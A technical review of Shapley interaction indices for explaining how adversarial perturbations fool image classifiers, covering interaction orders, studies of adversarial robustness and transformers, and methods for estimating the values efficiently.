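The four worths in a mixed difference are enough to check whether the sign of a pair's interaction depends on the output scale. The test compares the larger of v(S ∪ {i, j}) and v(S) with the larger of v(S ∪ {i}) and v(S ∪ {j}), then compares the smaller worth in each pair. If the first pair is at least as high in both comparisons and strictly higher in at least one, the interaction is positive on every increasing scale. If it is at least as low in both and strictly lower in at least one, the interaction is negative on every such scale. If each pair is strictly higher in one comparison, some increasing scale makes the interaction zero.

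An attack that has no effect until both changes are present passes this test, but regions A and B in the original three-unit game fail it. Without C, the worth is −4 with neither region, −3 with either one alone and +1 with both. Rescaling these three values to 0, 1 and 2 would make the effects of A and B additive.

If two players are worth 3 and 4 alone, 5 together and 0 when both are absent, their interaction is −2, but squaring the worths removes it, since 9 + 16 = 25. Such a scale is easy to find for four numbers, so removing one interaction this way doesn't show that it was spurious. The same transformation has to work for all the coalitions at once. *Beyond Additivity* (She, 2025) proposes a method that learns an increasing transformation to make all the worths as nearly additive as possible. Berrington de González and Cox think it a mistake to achieve additivity on a scale that nobody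 can interpret.

In the three-unit game, no increasing transformation of the margin can make the effects additive. With A off, the margin is higher for C alone (−2) than for B alone (−3), but with A on, it is higher for B (+1) than for C (−1). If the effects were additive on some increasing scale, the same unit would give the higher margin in both cases. The response to A must therefore depend on B or C on any such scale.

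This is much better evidence of combination than a non-zero index, but the network may only be adding two pieces of evidence and applying a cutoff. Neural networks often do this with ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. *How does this interaction affect me?* points out that ReLU(x₁ + x₂) already contains an interaction, because it isn't the sum of a function of x₁ and a function of x₂. A deep network contains a great many of these operations, so it is likely to have interactions even if its weights are random. Comparing the trained network with a randomly weighted copy, a check that Sarpong and Commey recommend for attributions in general, helps to separate what the network learned from what its architecture produces anyway.

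### The sign of an interaction

A positive interaction can be read as reinforcement and a negative one as duplication only when the units raise the worth. If two changes each lower the margin by 1, and together also lower it by 1, they duplicate each other, but their interaction is −1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = +1.

Negative interactions between helpful units are ambiguous too, because substitution and switching off can give the same value. Oh's taxonomy uses the three effects described earlier to tell them apart, and gives each feature one of six labels:

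| Label | Pattern |
|---|---|
| Inactive | No relevant effect, either alone or in context |
| Standalone | About the same effect alone and in context |
| Amplified | A larger effect in context |
| Reversed | Opposite effects alone and in context |
| Redundant | A smaller effect in context, with the other features making up for at least half of the loss |
| Gated | A smaller effect in context, with no such replacement |

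Existing kinds of measurement are enough to assign the labels. When Oh applied the rules to Shapley-based interaction values and included the total attribution of the other features, overall accuracy rose from about 0.50 to between 0.88 and 0.91. The labels depend on the smallest effect the analyst counts as relevant. With this threshold at a tenth of the output's standard deviation, labels on fitted models matched those on the true functions in about 95% of cases, but with a threshold ten times smaller, they matched in only 60% to 70%.

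Oh tested the taxonomy on tabular data, and it may mislabel units in adversarial perturbations. Suppose unit i raises the margin by 1 unless unit j is on, in which case i has no effect, and an unrelated unit k raises the margin by 5. The effect of i falls from 1 alone to 0 in context, while the other units together add 5. The taxonomy calls i redundant because the others raise the margin by more than the amount lost, even though j cancelled i's effect and k played no part in that. In a successful attack the other units nearly always raise the margin a lot, so this mistake could be common.

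Comparing i with j alone, in a fixed context, avoids the problem. If j by itself adds roughly what i would have added, the two are substitutes. If j by itself adds nothing, and i no longer adds anything once j is present, j has switched i off. These comparisons use the four worths already measured for the mixed difference.

Assuming that perturbations act in only one direction can also remove the ambiguity in a non-zero interaction. *Deep determinism and the assessment of mechanistic interaction* (2010) uses the example of an electrical circuit in which closing more switches can never turn the current off. Suppose likewise that perturbing more units can never make a wrong answer right again, and let the worth be 1 when the network is fooled and 0 otherwise. A mixed difference of +1 can then only mean that the attack needs both units in that context, and −1 that either is enough. Real networks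 don't always satisfy this assumption, but an analyst can check it directly in the four runs. Epidemiologists can rarely do this, because they can't observe the same patient with and without each exposure.

### From a perturbation to the features

Even a genuine interaction between two perturbation units may say little about the features they change. Take a model that multiplies its inputs, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂. For a perturbation (δ₁, δ₂), the mixed difference is exactly δ₁δ₂, wherever the input starts:

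| Perturbation | Interaction |
|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | +0.25 |
| (0.5, −0.5) | −0.25 |
| (0.5, 0.01) | +0.005 |

Although the model combines its inputs in the same way every time, reversing the direction of one perturbation reverses the sign of the interaction, and making one perturbation small almost removes it. An adversarial perturbation is a single direction that an algorithm computed to increase the loss. A positive interaction between the ear and the carpet therefore describes how the network responds to this particular pair of changes. Brightening the ear where the attack darkened it could give a negative interaction.

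Whether two perturbations interact can also depend on their size. At the input (1, 1), ReLU(x₁ + x₂) outputs 2. Lowering either number by 0.5 gives 1.5 and lowering both gives 1, so the interaction is 0. Lowering either number by 1.5 gives 0.5, but lowering both makes the sum negative, so ReLU outputs 0 and the interaction is +1. An attack limited to small perturbations could therefore miss combinations that matter when the same features change by more.

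The choice of units can also hide an interaction. If a coarser grid merges A and B from the original three-unit game into one region, the only remaining interaction is between that region and C, which is 2 − 1 + 2 − 4 = −1. The strong positive interaction between A and B no longer appears in the results. Units don't always matter this much. When Delaunay repeated word-level attributions using the smaller fragments that the language models process, the scores for how well the attributions identified influential text changed by no more than 0.03. The method of removing words made more difference, and in one task, replacing words with a placeholder instead of deleting them lowered such a score from 0.664 to 0.598.

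One remedy is to vary the perturbation. An analyst can reverse it, rescale it, run a different attack, and replace the same regions with parts of other photographs. If the ear and the carpet interact in most of these tests, the analyst can reasonably attribute the interaction to the features. Studies of the attack itself don't need this step, because their conclusions are about the perturbation and don't depend on premise 4.

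### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. It includes the exact output, the units, the reference input, the sampling method and its random seeds, and the known ways in which the method could fail in that setting. An interaction needs some further details. *shapiq* (2024), which presents software for computing Shapley interactions, lists the choice of an unsuitable index among the causes of misinterpretation, so the report should name the index. To support a claim about features in combination, it should also include:

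- the separate worths behind the important mixed differences, and the average absolute mixed difference, so that readers can find cancellations and interpret the sign;
- whether the interaction keeps its sign on other increasing scales, with the wrong class fixed;
- the same interaction in a network with random weights;
- results for other perturbations of the same regions and for at least one other division into units.

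For the three-unit game, an analyst could report a Shapley interaction of 2.5 points between A and B on the logit margin, the average of their mixed differences of 3 without C and 2 with it. If the same wrong class scored highest in all eight runs, the analyst could add that no increasing transformation of the margin makes the three units additive, and conclude that the network's response to this change in A depends on whether B or C has changed. To say that the network relies on the contents of regions A and B in combination, the analyst would still need to find the pattern under other perturbations, including some not optimized to fool the network.

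## How interactions change with the number of other units present

The interaction of 2.5 between regions A and B is the average of their mixed differences when C is off (3) and when C is on (2). With 256 units, the same index averages over contexts of 255 different sizes. Separating the contexts by size shows how the interaction changes as more of the perturbation is switched on.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Technical Note*, define the interaction of order m as the average mixed difference over contexts of exactly m other units:

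I_ij^(m) = average of Δ_ij(S) over all S ⊆ N∖{i, j} with |S| = m.

The order runs from 0 to n − 2, and the pairwise interaction is the plain average over all the orders:

I_ij = [1/(n − 1)] Σ_{m=0}^{n−2} I_ij^(m).

Summing the interactions over all orders instead of averaging them would give a result n − 1 times too large. In the three-unit game, A and B have an interaction of 3 at order 0 and 2 at order 1, and each of the other two pairs has 0 at order 0 and −1 at order 1.

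### What the order counts

The order counts the units that are on, not the units that an effect needs. Suppose A and B have a joint dividend of 3 and no larger set containing them has a dividend. Their interaction is then 3 at every order, even with 254 other units on, because the others make no difference to it. In general,

I_ij^(m) = Σ_{q=0}^{m} C(m, q) D_ij^(q),

where C(m, q) is the number of ways to choose q units from m, and D_ij^(q) is the average dividend of the sets that consist of i, j and q others. Zhang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that each order mixes effects of different sizes, and they propose D_ij^(q) as a "purified" alternative.

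Large contexts contain many small sets, so small-scale effects can add up to a large high-order interaction. If every set of three units that contains i and j has a dividend of 0.01, and every other set containing both has a dividend of 0, their interaction rises from 0 at order 0 to 2.43 at order 243. This interaction comes entirely from groups of three, although researchers often describe high-order interactions as complex collaborations across most of an image.

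### Adding the orders up to the output

Unit A's average contribution is 1 when no other units are on, 2.5 when one is and 3 when both are. Each increase equals the average of A's interactions with the other units before the additional unit is turned on. The first increase, 1.5, is the average of A's interactions with B (3) and C (0) when no other units are on. The second, 0.5, is the average of its interaction with B when C is on (2) and with C when B is on (−1).

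An interaction of order m therefore raises a unit's average contribution at every larger context size, and there are n − 1 − m of those. The Shapley value averages over n sizes, and each step averages over n − 1 partners, which gives the weight in the full decomposition:

v(N) − v(∅) = Σ_i [v({i}) − v(∅)] + Σ_{i≠j} Σ_{m=0}^{n−2} [(n − 1 − m) / (n(n − 1))] I_ij^(m).

The second sum counts every pair twice, once as (i, j) and once as (j, i). With three units, the weights are 1/3 at order 0 and 1/6 at order 1, which double to 2/3 and 1/3. The single-unit effects are 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. The order-0 interactions contribute 2/3 × (3 + 0 + 0) = 2, and the order-1 interactions contribute 1/3 × (2 − 1 − 1) = 0. This gives the correct total, 4 + 2 + 0 = 6. Counting each pair once would give 5.

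An interaction's weight in the network's output shrinks as its order increases, where order is the number of other units present. With 256 units, an interaction at order 0 counts 255 times as much as one of the same size at order 254, so a large high-order interaction may have only a small effect on the output.

Whether low orders get more weight depends on the starting point. For each pair, the weighted sum over orders equals the Shapley–Taylor term, so that term also depends on the starting point. If an analyst instead starts from the full perturbation and switches units off, high orders get more weight. The single-unit effects are then what each unit adds when it is switched on last, and they sum to 3 + 3 + 1 = 7. The interactions subtract 1, so the total is again 6.

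### What an attack changes

In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used this decomposition to study how attacks fool image classifiers. Their players are 256 patches of the image, not parts of the perturbation. Patches in the coalition stay visible, and the average value over many images replaces the rest. The worth of a coalition is the natural logarithm of the probability of the true class. They constructed this game for the clean and attacked versions of each image, using the same masking. For each order, they estimated interactions from 200 random pairs of patches and 100 random contexts per pair.

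The experiments used six convolutional networks trained on the ImageNet photograph collection (three ResNets, a Wide-ResNet, a DenseNet and VGG-16), each in a standard and an adversarially trained version. They also included PointNet++, which classifies three-dimensional shapes. The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), a multi-step method that keeps the perturbation within a size limit, here 32/255 in the L-infinity norm. For a fair comparison, the untargeted attacks were adjusted so that the true-class logit fell by about 8 on each image.

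The attacks mainly changed high-order interactions. In the standard ResNet-18, interactions below order 0.5n fell slightly, while the average at order 0.95n fell from 0.01 to −0.059. More attack steps produced larger changes. When the number of steps increased from 4 to 32, the drop at order 0.95n grew from 0.23 to 0.61, and the drop at order 0.7n grew from 0.05 to 0.15.

Ren and colleagues measured eleven orders and reported each one's share of the total change in ResNet-18. Multiplying those shares by n − 1 − m and rescaling them to 100% gives approximate weighted shares. A selection of the eleven orders shows the difference:

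| Order | Standard, raw | Adversarially trained, raw | Standard, weighted | Adversarially trained, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1n | 0.3% | 1.6% | 2% | 5% |
| 0.3n | 0.8% | 5.5% | 4% | 13% |
| 0.5n | 2.1% | 9.5% | 7% | 16% |
| 0.7n | 6.6% | 10.0% | 13% | 10% |
| 0.9n | 21.9% | 14.4% | 14% | 5% |
| 0.95n | 38.3% | 16.0% | 12% | 2% |

In the standard network, the change at order 0.95n is more than 100 times the change at 0.1n before weighting, but only about six or seven times after weighting. High orders therefore still dominate, but much less. In the adversarially trained network, the raw change also peaks at the highest order, but the weighted change is largest at middle orders. Ren and colleagues also plot weighted results for their other networks and conclude that low and middle orders account for more of the effect after adversarial training.

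These weighted figures are useful for comparing orders but do not account for the output. Over all pairs, order m contributes n − 1 − m times its average interaction to the output. If the sampled pairs were typical, the shares in ResNet-18 and the fall of 0.069 at order 0.95n would imply that the attack lowered the log-probability by more than 100. That is not credible, because the attack lowers the true-class logit by 8. The sampled pairs probably interact more strongly than most.

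Ren and colleagues also leave out the 256 single-patch effects because each is usually small, but small effects can add up. In the three-unit game, the single-unit effects make up 4 of the 6 points.

### What carries over to perturbation units

The definition of order and the weighted decomposition hold in any coalition game, including one whose players are perturbation units. The finding about attacks does not carry over, because it compares interactions between visible patches before and after an attack. Take the model that multiplies two numbers, with an original input of (1, 1) and a masking value of 0:

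| Attacked input | Interaction between inputs, before | Interaction between inputs, after | Interaction between perturbation units |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (2, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |

The first attack changes only one number, so its two perturbation units cannot interact, yet the interaction between the inputs halves. The second attack leaves the interaction between the inputs unchanged, although its two changes interact. A large change in high-order interactions between patches therefore doesn't show that perturbation units reinforce each other mostly when many of them are present. Testing this requires computing the interactions of each order in the perturbation game itself.

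### An account of adversarial training

Ren and colleagues explain the difference between the two kinds of network with a measure they call disentanglement. For a pair of patches and a given order, it is the absolute value of the average mixed difference divided by the average absolute mixed difference. It is 1 if the pair's effect has the same sign in every context and 0 if positive and negative effects cancel completely. Adversarially trained networks scored higher, especially at low orders.

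They conclude that adversarial training teaches a network low-order interactions that are specific to one class. In their example, small groups of patches show a peacock's body and a green garden. If these groups are already clear evidence for a peacock, an attacker will find it hard to combine them into a large pattern that the network classifies as a bicycle, so the attack has to change the low-order interactions themselves.

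This explanation fits the results, but disentanglement tests it only indirectly, by measuring whether a pair's effect on one class has a consistent sign across contexts. A pair of patches could consistently support both "peacock" and "bicycle", scoring 1 for both without helping to tell them apart. Comparing the same pair's interactions for several classes would test the explanation more directly.

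### Explaining other defences

Ren and colleagues use the same idea to explain four other results about attacks and defences. One is a method that detects adversarial images by removing each part of the input separately and recording how much the predicted class's score changes. This change measures the part's contribution when all the other parts are present, which is the only context size that includes interactions of the highest order. If attacks mainly change those interactions, the changes in score should make the attacks detectable.

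Ren and colleagues also tried to undo an attack by running another attack towards the true class. The average L2 distance from the original image rose from 9.72 to 13.57 for a standard ResNet-18, but fell from 18.69 to 11.45 for the adversarially trained version. They attribute the decrease to low-order interactions, which depend on less of the surrounding perturbation and should be easier to reverse. They also use high-order interactions to explain why attacks affect the fine structure that disappears when an image is compressed to a lower matrix rank.

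Their most direct test concerns cutout, a training method that masks a square region of each image. They argue that masking removes high-order interactions, and that dropping scattered pixels should therefore also help. They took adversarial images that had fooled each standard network, and either masked a square covering a quarter of the image or replaced 30% of the pixels, chosen at random, with the average of the surrounding pixels. The table gives the share of images that each method corrected:

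| Standard network | Square mask | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 7.1% | 44.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 10.6% | 52.3% |
| DenseNet-161 | 11.3% | 56.4% |

The experiment doesn't isolate high-order interactions. Replacing pixels with local averages removes part of the perturbation and smooths the image, and either could correct the prediction. The attacks also stopped as soon as they succeeded, so many images may have barely crossed the decision boundary.

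Dropping pixels affects low orders as well as high ones. If a share α of n units disappears, k = (1 − α)n remain, so contexts of more than k − 2 other units become impossible. For the orders that remain, Ren and colleagues' formula reduces the weight of order m to (k − 1 − m)/(n − 1 − m) of its original value. Dropping 30% of the units leaves about 70% of the weight at order 0 and 40% at order 0.5n, so the effect on low orders is larger than the slight one they describe. In *Interpreting and Boosting Dropout from a Game-Theoretic View*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) studied dropout inside networks during training. They found that low orders made up most of the interaction and that dropout suppressed them.

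### Objections to the main finding

High-order interactions are more sensitive to attacks partly because of how the game works. The clean and attacked versions are identical when every patch is masked, and at order m they differ in at most m + 2 patches. A mixed difference therefore involves about 28 attacked patches out of 256 at order 0.1n, compared with about 245 at order 0.95n. This gives an attack much less opportunity to change the low orders, whatever the network has learned. Ren and colleagues make a similar observation in their theoretical argument, which uses the uncertainty of the prediction as the worth and equates the resulting interactions with mutual information. They use this observation to explain why high orders are sensitive, but it is also a reason not to read much into the sensitivity. The comparison between standard and adversarially trained networks is stronger evidence,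 because both use the same masking.

The choice of output is another concern, since a log-probability can create interactions that the logits do not have. The log-probability is nearly flat when the network is confident, as it often is on a clean image, and steeper after an attack. Ren and colleagues repeated the analysis for the attack's target class and for the other classes combined, and found that high-order interactions usually increased. This fits their account, but both outputs are also nonlinear in the logits, unlike the difference between two fixed logits.

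They also used zero instead of the average as the masking value in ResNet-18, and the main pattern remained. A ResNet-50 with a different defence, randomized smoothing, gave similar results to the adversarially trained networks. These checks make it less likely that the pattern depends on one replacement value or one defence, but all the image classifiers were convolutional.

### Tests on transformers

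Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Understanding of Misclassification*, tested two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and AlexNet, and two vision transformers, Swin-T and DeiT-Ti. Transformers divide an image into patches and combine information from distant patches directly. The worth was the log-odds of the true class, which does not flatten out as the network becomes confident. They used fifty ImageNet photographs and an L-infinity limit of 16/255.

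In ResNet-18, the attack again made interactions strongly negative at orders from about 0.8n upwards, so the flattening of the log-probability can't fully explain Ren and colleagues' result. AlexNet behaved similarly. In Swin-T, however, interactions shifted only slightly towards negative values, and from the middle orders upwards they were spread almost evenly around zero. DeiT-Ti showed nearly the same pattern.

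Sumiyasu and colleagues suggest that this may reflect Swin-T's greater robustness. When perturbations were limited to 0.25/255, attacks fooled Swin-T on 54.5% of images and ResNet-18 on 65.2%. But in a separate test at 16/255, the limit used in the interaction experiment, attacks fooled both networks on all 1,000 images. An attack can therefore succeed without a collapse of high-order interactions, at least with this masking and definition of worth.

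The two kinds of network also differed in how their interactions related to transfer. Sumiyasu and colleagues split the adversarial images at the median interaction for each order. Among images made with ResNet-18, those above the median at high orders transferred better than those below it, but among images made with Swin-T, they transferred worse. The study used only fifty photographs, so this difference is more a reason to doubt a general rule than evidence for a separate rule for each kind of network.

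Absolute values alone would have hidden some of these differences. On clean images, the absolute interactions of all four networks followed a similar curve, high at both ends, but the signed interactions differed.

### Weak interactions at middle orders

*Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) reports that interactions in image and tabular networks were usually strong below order 0.1n and above 0.9n, and weak around 0.5n. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in five kinds of vision transformer and four language transformers, including BERT. *MogaNet* (2022) reports extremely high-order interactions in vision transformers such as DeiT, and uses the weak interactions at middle orders to guide the design of a different architecture.

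The explanation in both of Deng and colleagues' papers is that middle orders are hard to learn. There are C(n − 2, m) contexts of order m, by far the most in the middle, and the 2025 paper argues that the training signals from so many different contexts largely cancel. Under the assumption that these signals average zero, the learning strength of order m is proportional to

(n − m − 1) / √C(n − 2, m).

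With 256 patches, this formula would make learning at middle orders about 10^37 times weaker than at order 0, which is far too weak to match the measured curves. Deng and colleagues get a close match by replacing n with a much smaller "effective" number of variables, arguing that networks learn redundant features. Because they can adjust this number, the match is weaker evidence for the formula.

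Cancellation could also affect the measurement, because Deng and colleagues average the mixed differences over contexts before taking the absolute value. The denominator of Ren and colleagues' disentanglement measure takes absolute values first, so it would show whether middle-order effects are weak or just vary in sign across contexts.

### Training networks to favour certain orders

The transformer curves come from unattacked inputs, so they don't show which orders an attack changes. For robustness, Deng and colleagues' 2025 paper instead trains small networks to favour different orders and then attacks them. An additional loss rewards correct predictions, or penalizes confident ones, based on the difference between the network's outputs for larger and smaller visible subsets. The networks had five or eight layers and classified two tabular datasets, one about income and one about television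 commercials. Their accuracy under a PGD attack was:

| Network favours | Income, 5 layers | Income, 8 layers | Commercials, 5 layers | Commercials, 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low orders | 42.4% | 44.7% | 29.8% | 28.9% |
| No particular order | 38.2% | 39.3% | 27.0% | 25.9% |
| Middle orders | 15.9% | 18.1% | 23.7% | 22.6% |
| High orders | 7.3% | 2.0% | 22.0% | 20.6% |

This is better evidence for a link with robustness than a comparison of existing networks, because the experimenters changed the interactions deliberately. The ranking is the same in all four columns, though the differences are much smaller for commercials. The additional loss also trains the network on partly masked inputs and can change its confidence, and either effect might change robustness independently of interaction order. The inputs have only 12 or 10 variables, so a "high-order" context contains at most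 ten other variables, far fewer than in an image.

*Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) also finds that high-order effects are more sensitive to PGD attacks, but it uses "order" for the number of units in the interacting set, which avoids mixing small sets into high orders. This definition has a different weakness if the effects are dividends. A dividend is a sum of worths with alternating signs, with four terms for two units and 1,024 for ten. Small changes in the worths can accumulate in a long sum, so larger sets may be more sensitive partly because their dividends have more terms.

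## Computing the values when there are many units

The three-unit game takes eight runs of the network. Each additional unit doubles the number of coalitions, so running all of them soon becomes impossible. At 1,000 images per second, it would take:

| Units | Coalitions | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 second |
| 20 | about 1 million | 17 minutes |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 12 days |
| 40 | about 1 trillion | 35 years |
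| 256 | about 10^77 | – |
| 50,176 (every pixel of a 224 × 224 photograph) | about 10^15,104 | – |

Every coalition's worth has a non-zero weight in every Shapley value and every pairwise interaction. Computing these values exactly therefore requires a run for every coalition, unless we make some assumption about the network. To reduce the number of runs, researchers merge units, estimate the values from a sample, compute only an average, or replace the network with a simpler function.

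### Merging pixels

With 16 regions there are 65,536 coalitions, which take about a minute to evaluate. The values are exact for those regions, but they don't show interactions within a region. The grid of 256 regions that Wang and colleagues use is far too large for exact computation, so merging units into regions usually has to be combined with another method.

Testing only neighbouring regions reduces the number of pairs in that grid from 32,640 to 480. Wang and colleagues draw their maps of interactions this way because they find adjacent units usually interact much more strongly than distant ones. This approach misses interactions between distant regions, such as a cat's ear and a carpet on the other side of the picture.

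### Sampling orders and contexts

The Shapley value averages a unit's marginal contributions over all orders, so averaging them over a random sample of orders gives an estimate.

Each order takes n − 1 new runs, because the original and fully perturbed images are the same in every order. One order gives an unbiased estimate for every unit, and the credits always add up to the full effect.

After m orders, the standard error of a unit's estimate is σ/√m, where σ is the standard deviation of its contribution across orders. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many orders. For unit A in the three-unit game, σ is 1.21, so a standard error of 0.1 takes about 150 orders. With 256 units and the same σ, those 150 orders would take about 38,000 runs. But if an attack raises the margin by 6, the average unit gets only 0.023, less than a quarter of the standard error.

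Using each sampled order together with its reverse can greatly reduce the variance of the estimates. In the three-unit game, the variance of A's estimate is 13 times smaller with one order and its reverse than with two independent orders. If no dividend involves more than two units, a single order and its reverse give every Shapley value exactly, because each member of a pair comes last in one of the two orders.

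One pairwise interaction can be estimated by choosing a context size from 0 to n − 2 with equal probability, choosing a random context of that size, and computing the mixed difference from four runs. A 256-region grid has 32,640 pairs, so using 100 contexts for each pair would take about 13 million runs.

Regression methods need fewer runs because they use each run to estimate many interactions at once, but pairs are still harder to estimate than single units. In *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks*, Heidari, Li and Rabusseau (2026) tested one such method, KernelSHAP-IQ, on a small network trained on diabetes data. They compared its estimates with exact values using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional. With a limit of 100 runs, the similarity averaged 0.990 for single features, 0.498 for pairs and 0.085 for sets of three.

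With a budget of 1,000 runs, the figure for pairs rose only to 0.633, and the figure for single features fell to 0.980. This is surprising because the networks in these tests had at most ten features, and so at most 1,024 coalitions. The method may do better with other settings.

Explanations that take missing values from a dataset have a further source of error, the choice of background rows. When Oh repeated the same explanations ten times with different background rows, the Shapley interaction values for truly interacting pairs had a standard deviation of 31% of their mean, even though the calculation covered every coalition. A perturbation game avoids this error because its only reference is the original input.

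### The mean interaction from 2n + 2 runs

The average interaction over all pairs takes much less computation than the individual values. It follows from the dividends that a unit's interactions with all the others sum to its contribution when it joins last minus its contribution when it joins first.

Wang and colleagues derive the sum of unit i's interactions with all other units without using dividends. The interaction I_ij is the Shapley value of j when i is always on, minus the Shapley value of j when i is always off. By efficiency, the Shapley values of the units other than i add up to v(N) − v({i}) when i is on and to v(N∖{i}) − v(∅) when i is off. Subtracting the second total from the first shows that the interactions sum to v(N) − v({i}) − v(N∖{i}) + v(∅).

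Averaging over i and dividing by the n − 1 partners gives the mean interaction:

mean I = [1/(n − 1)] × average over i of [v(N) − v(N∖{i}) − v({i}) + v(∅)].

Computing the mean pairwise interaction exactly takes 2n + 2 runs of the network: one on the original image, one on the fully perturbed image, n on images with only one unit perturbed, and n on images with all but one perturbed. For 256 regions, that is 514 runs. The computation is fast enough for Wang and colleagues to use the mean as a penalty while an attack is running, with the aim of producing perturbations that transfer better to other networks.

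In the three-unit game, the sums for A, B and C are 2, 2 and −1, which average 1. Each unit has two partners, so dividing the average by 2 gives 0.5. This equals the mean of the three pairwise interactions, 2.5, −0.5 and −0.5.

The factor 1/(n − 1) is easy to forget. Wang and colleagues omit it in an appendix, which makes the result 255 times too large for a 256-region grid. The averages they report for one standard attack on four networks, 0.42 to 0.93, may be too large for the same reason. If these were true means over 256 regions, the average region would add over 100 more margin points when it joined last than when it joined first, which is hard to believe.

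The mean can also be zero when strong positive and negative interactions cancel, and it does not show which pairs interact. In a 256-region grid, a single pair with an interaction of 2.5 would raise the mean by less than 0.0001. The formula also uses only the smallest and largest coalitions. In the attack that needs any two of three changes, each unit adds nothing when it joins first or last, so the mean is zero even though the units depend on each other in every context.

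Oh uses the same difference to choose which pairs to examine, computing it for each feature against many background rows, ranking the features by its average absolute value, and testing pairs only among the top 12. For one dataset in that study, which has 226 features, this reduces the number of pairs from 25,425 to 66. Taking absolute values prevents effects in different rows from cancelling. But a feature that reinforces one partner and duplicates another can still get a score near zero, because the difference sums the feature's interactions with all its partners before the absolute value is taken.

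### Estimating interactions from second derivatives

For small perturbations of a smooth function, calculus can replace most of the runs. Let f be the number read from the network, g its gradient at the original input x, and H its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The entry H_ij is the rate at which the slope for input i changes as input j increases. To second order,

v(S) ≈ f(x) + Σ_{a in S} g_a δ_a + ½ Σ_{a, b in S} δ_a H_ab δ_b.

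In the mixed difference of i and j, the constant, the gradient terms and every quadratic term that doesn't contain both units cancel. The two that remain, ½ δ_i H_ij δ_j and ½ δ_j H_ji δ_i, are equal. Their sum is the same in every context, and the weights in I_ij add up to one, so

I_ij ≈ δ_i H_ij δ_j.

Summing this product over all pairs of pixels, one from each region, estimates the interaction between two regions. Computing one row of the Hessian takes about as much computation as a few gradients and gives the estimated interactions of one pixel with all the others. The full Hessian for a 224 × 224 colour photograph has about 23 billion entries.

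The mixed difference of a smooth function equals δ_i δ_j times the average of H_ij over the rectangle whose corners are the four inputs in the mixed difference. The estimate uses only the value of H_ij at the original input, so it is exact for f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, where H₁₂ is 1 everywhere. But suppose f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂² and the perturbation (1, 1) is applied at (0, 0). The output rises from 0 to 1 only when both units are perturbed, so their interaction is 1. The estimate is 0 because H₁₂ = 2x₂ is zero at the starting point.

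ReLU networks are a more serious problem. They are made of flat pieces joined at creases, so the second derivatives of their logits are zero almost everywhere, and all their interactions come from crossing creases. When Wang and colleagues examined Hessians, they replaced ReLU with Softplus, a smooth curve that gets closer to ReLU as a parameter β increases. This doesn't necessarily help. For a network that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂), with an input of (1, 1) and a perturbation of (−1.5, −1.5), the results are:

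| Function | Actual interaction | Hessian estimate |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 0 |
| Softplus, β = 1 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 0.999 | 0.00000005 |

The estimate gets worse as the smooth function more closely approximates the original, because the bend becomes concentrated in a small area far from the starting point.

When the loss is the worth, a ReLU network has a non-zero Hessian, but almost everywhere all of the curvature comes from the softmax, so the estimate measures only the interaction that the output scale creates.

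Wang and colleagues use the approximation to argue that multi-step attacks produce larger mean interactions than single-step ones. They drop the higher powers of H because its individual entries are small, but this reason is insufficient because the powers of a large matrix can have larger entries than the matrix itself. If every entry of a 3,072 × 3,072 Hessian were 0.001, the entries of its square would be about 0.003 and those of its cube about 0.009. The dropped terms also contain powers of the attack's step size, which could still make them small.

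Integrated Hessians, a method by Janizek and colleagues, uses second derivatives along the straight line from the original input to the perturbed one. It applies integrated gradients twice, which gives each ordered pair of different inputs the term

δ_i δ_j ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ s t H_ij(x + s t δ) ds dt.

These terms and the main effects add up to the full change in the output, but the terms are not estimates of I_ij. For x₁x₂ with both perturbations equal to 1, the interaction is 1, but Integrated Hessians gives ¼ to each of the two orderings and ¼ to each main effect. Like the simpler estimate, Integrated Hessians misses the creases of a ReLU network.

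### Splitting each pixel into smaller parts

Wang and colleagues' 2021 paper on attributions and interactions uses first derivatives instead. The method has four steps:

1. Divide each pixel's perturbation δ_i into K equal parts, and treat all nK parts as players.
2. For each coalition size, draw T random sets of parts and apply them to the image.
3. Compute the gradient at each of these images, and multiply it by the size of a part to estimate what one more part would add.
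4. Average these estimates for each pixel's parts and multiply by K.

One backward pass gives the gradient for every pixel, so nKT passes are enough to compute all the values. The formula in the main paper multiplies by a binomial coefficient where it should divide, but the formula is correct in the supplement.

The supplement also proves that the values of the parts satisfy linearity and efficiency. But they are the Shapley values of a different game. In the original game, a pixel's perturbation is either on or off, whereas in the new one it can be partly on. When K is large, a random set containing a fraction t of all the parts contains close to a fraction t of each pixel's parts. The image is therefore close to x + tδ, the original with the whole perturbation at reduced strength. Averaging over all set sizes gives

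φ_i → δ_i ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x + tδ) dt,

which is the integrated gradients formula. Increasing K doesn't bring the result closer to the on/off Shapley value.

The function x₁x₂² shows the change. With both perturbations equal to 1, neither unit has any effect without the other, so their on/off Shapley values are ½ each. Integrated gradients gives ⅓ to the first and ⅔ to the second. For other values of K, the results are:

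| K | Unit 1 | Unit 2, exact | Unit 2, using gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.417 | 0.583 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 0.350 | 0.650 | 0.600 |
| 100 | 0.335 | 0.665 | 0.660 |
| Limit | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

The gradient is a poor estimate of what a part adds when there are few parts, and although the estimate is good when there are many, it is then for the wrong game. Integrated gradients is a reasonable attribution method, but an analyst who wants it can average the gradients at perhaps 100 evenly spaced points along the path, whereas the sub-pixel method takes 313,600 passes for 3,136 units (blocks of 4 × 4 pixels) with K and T both equal to 10.

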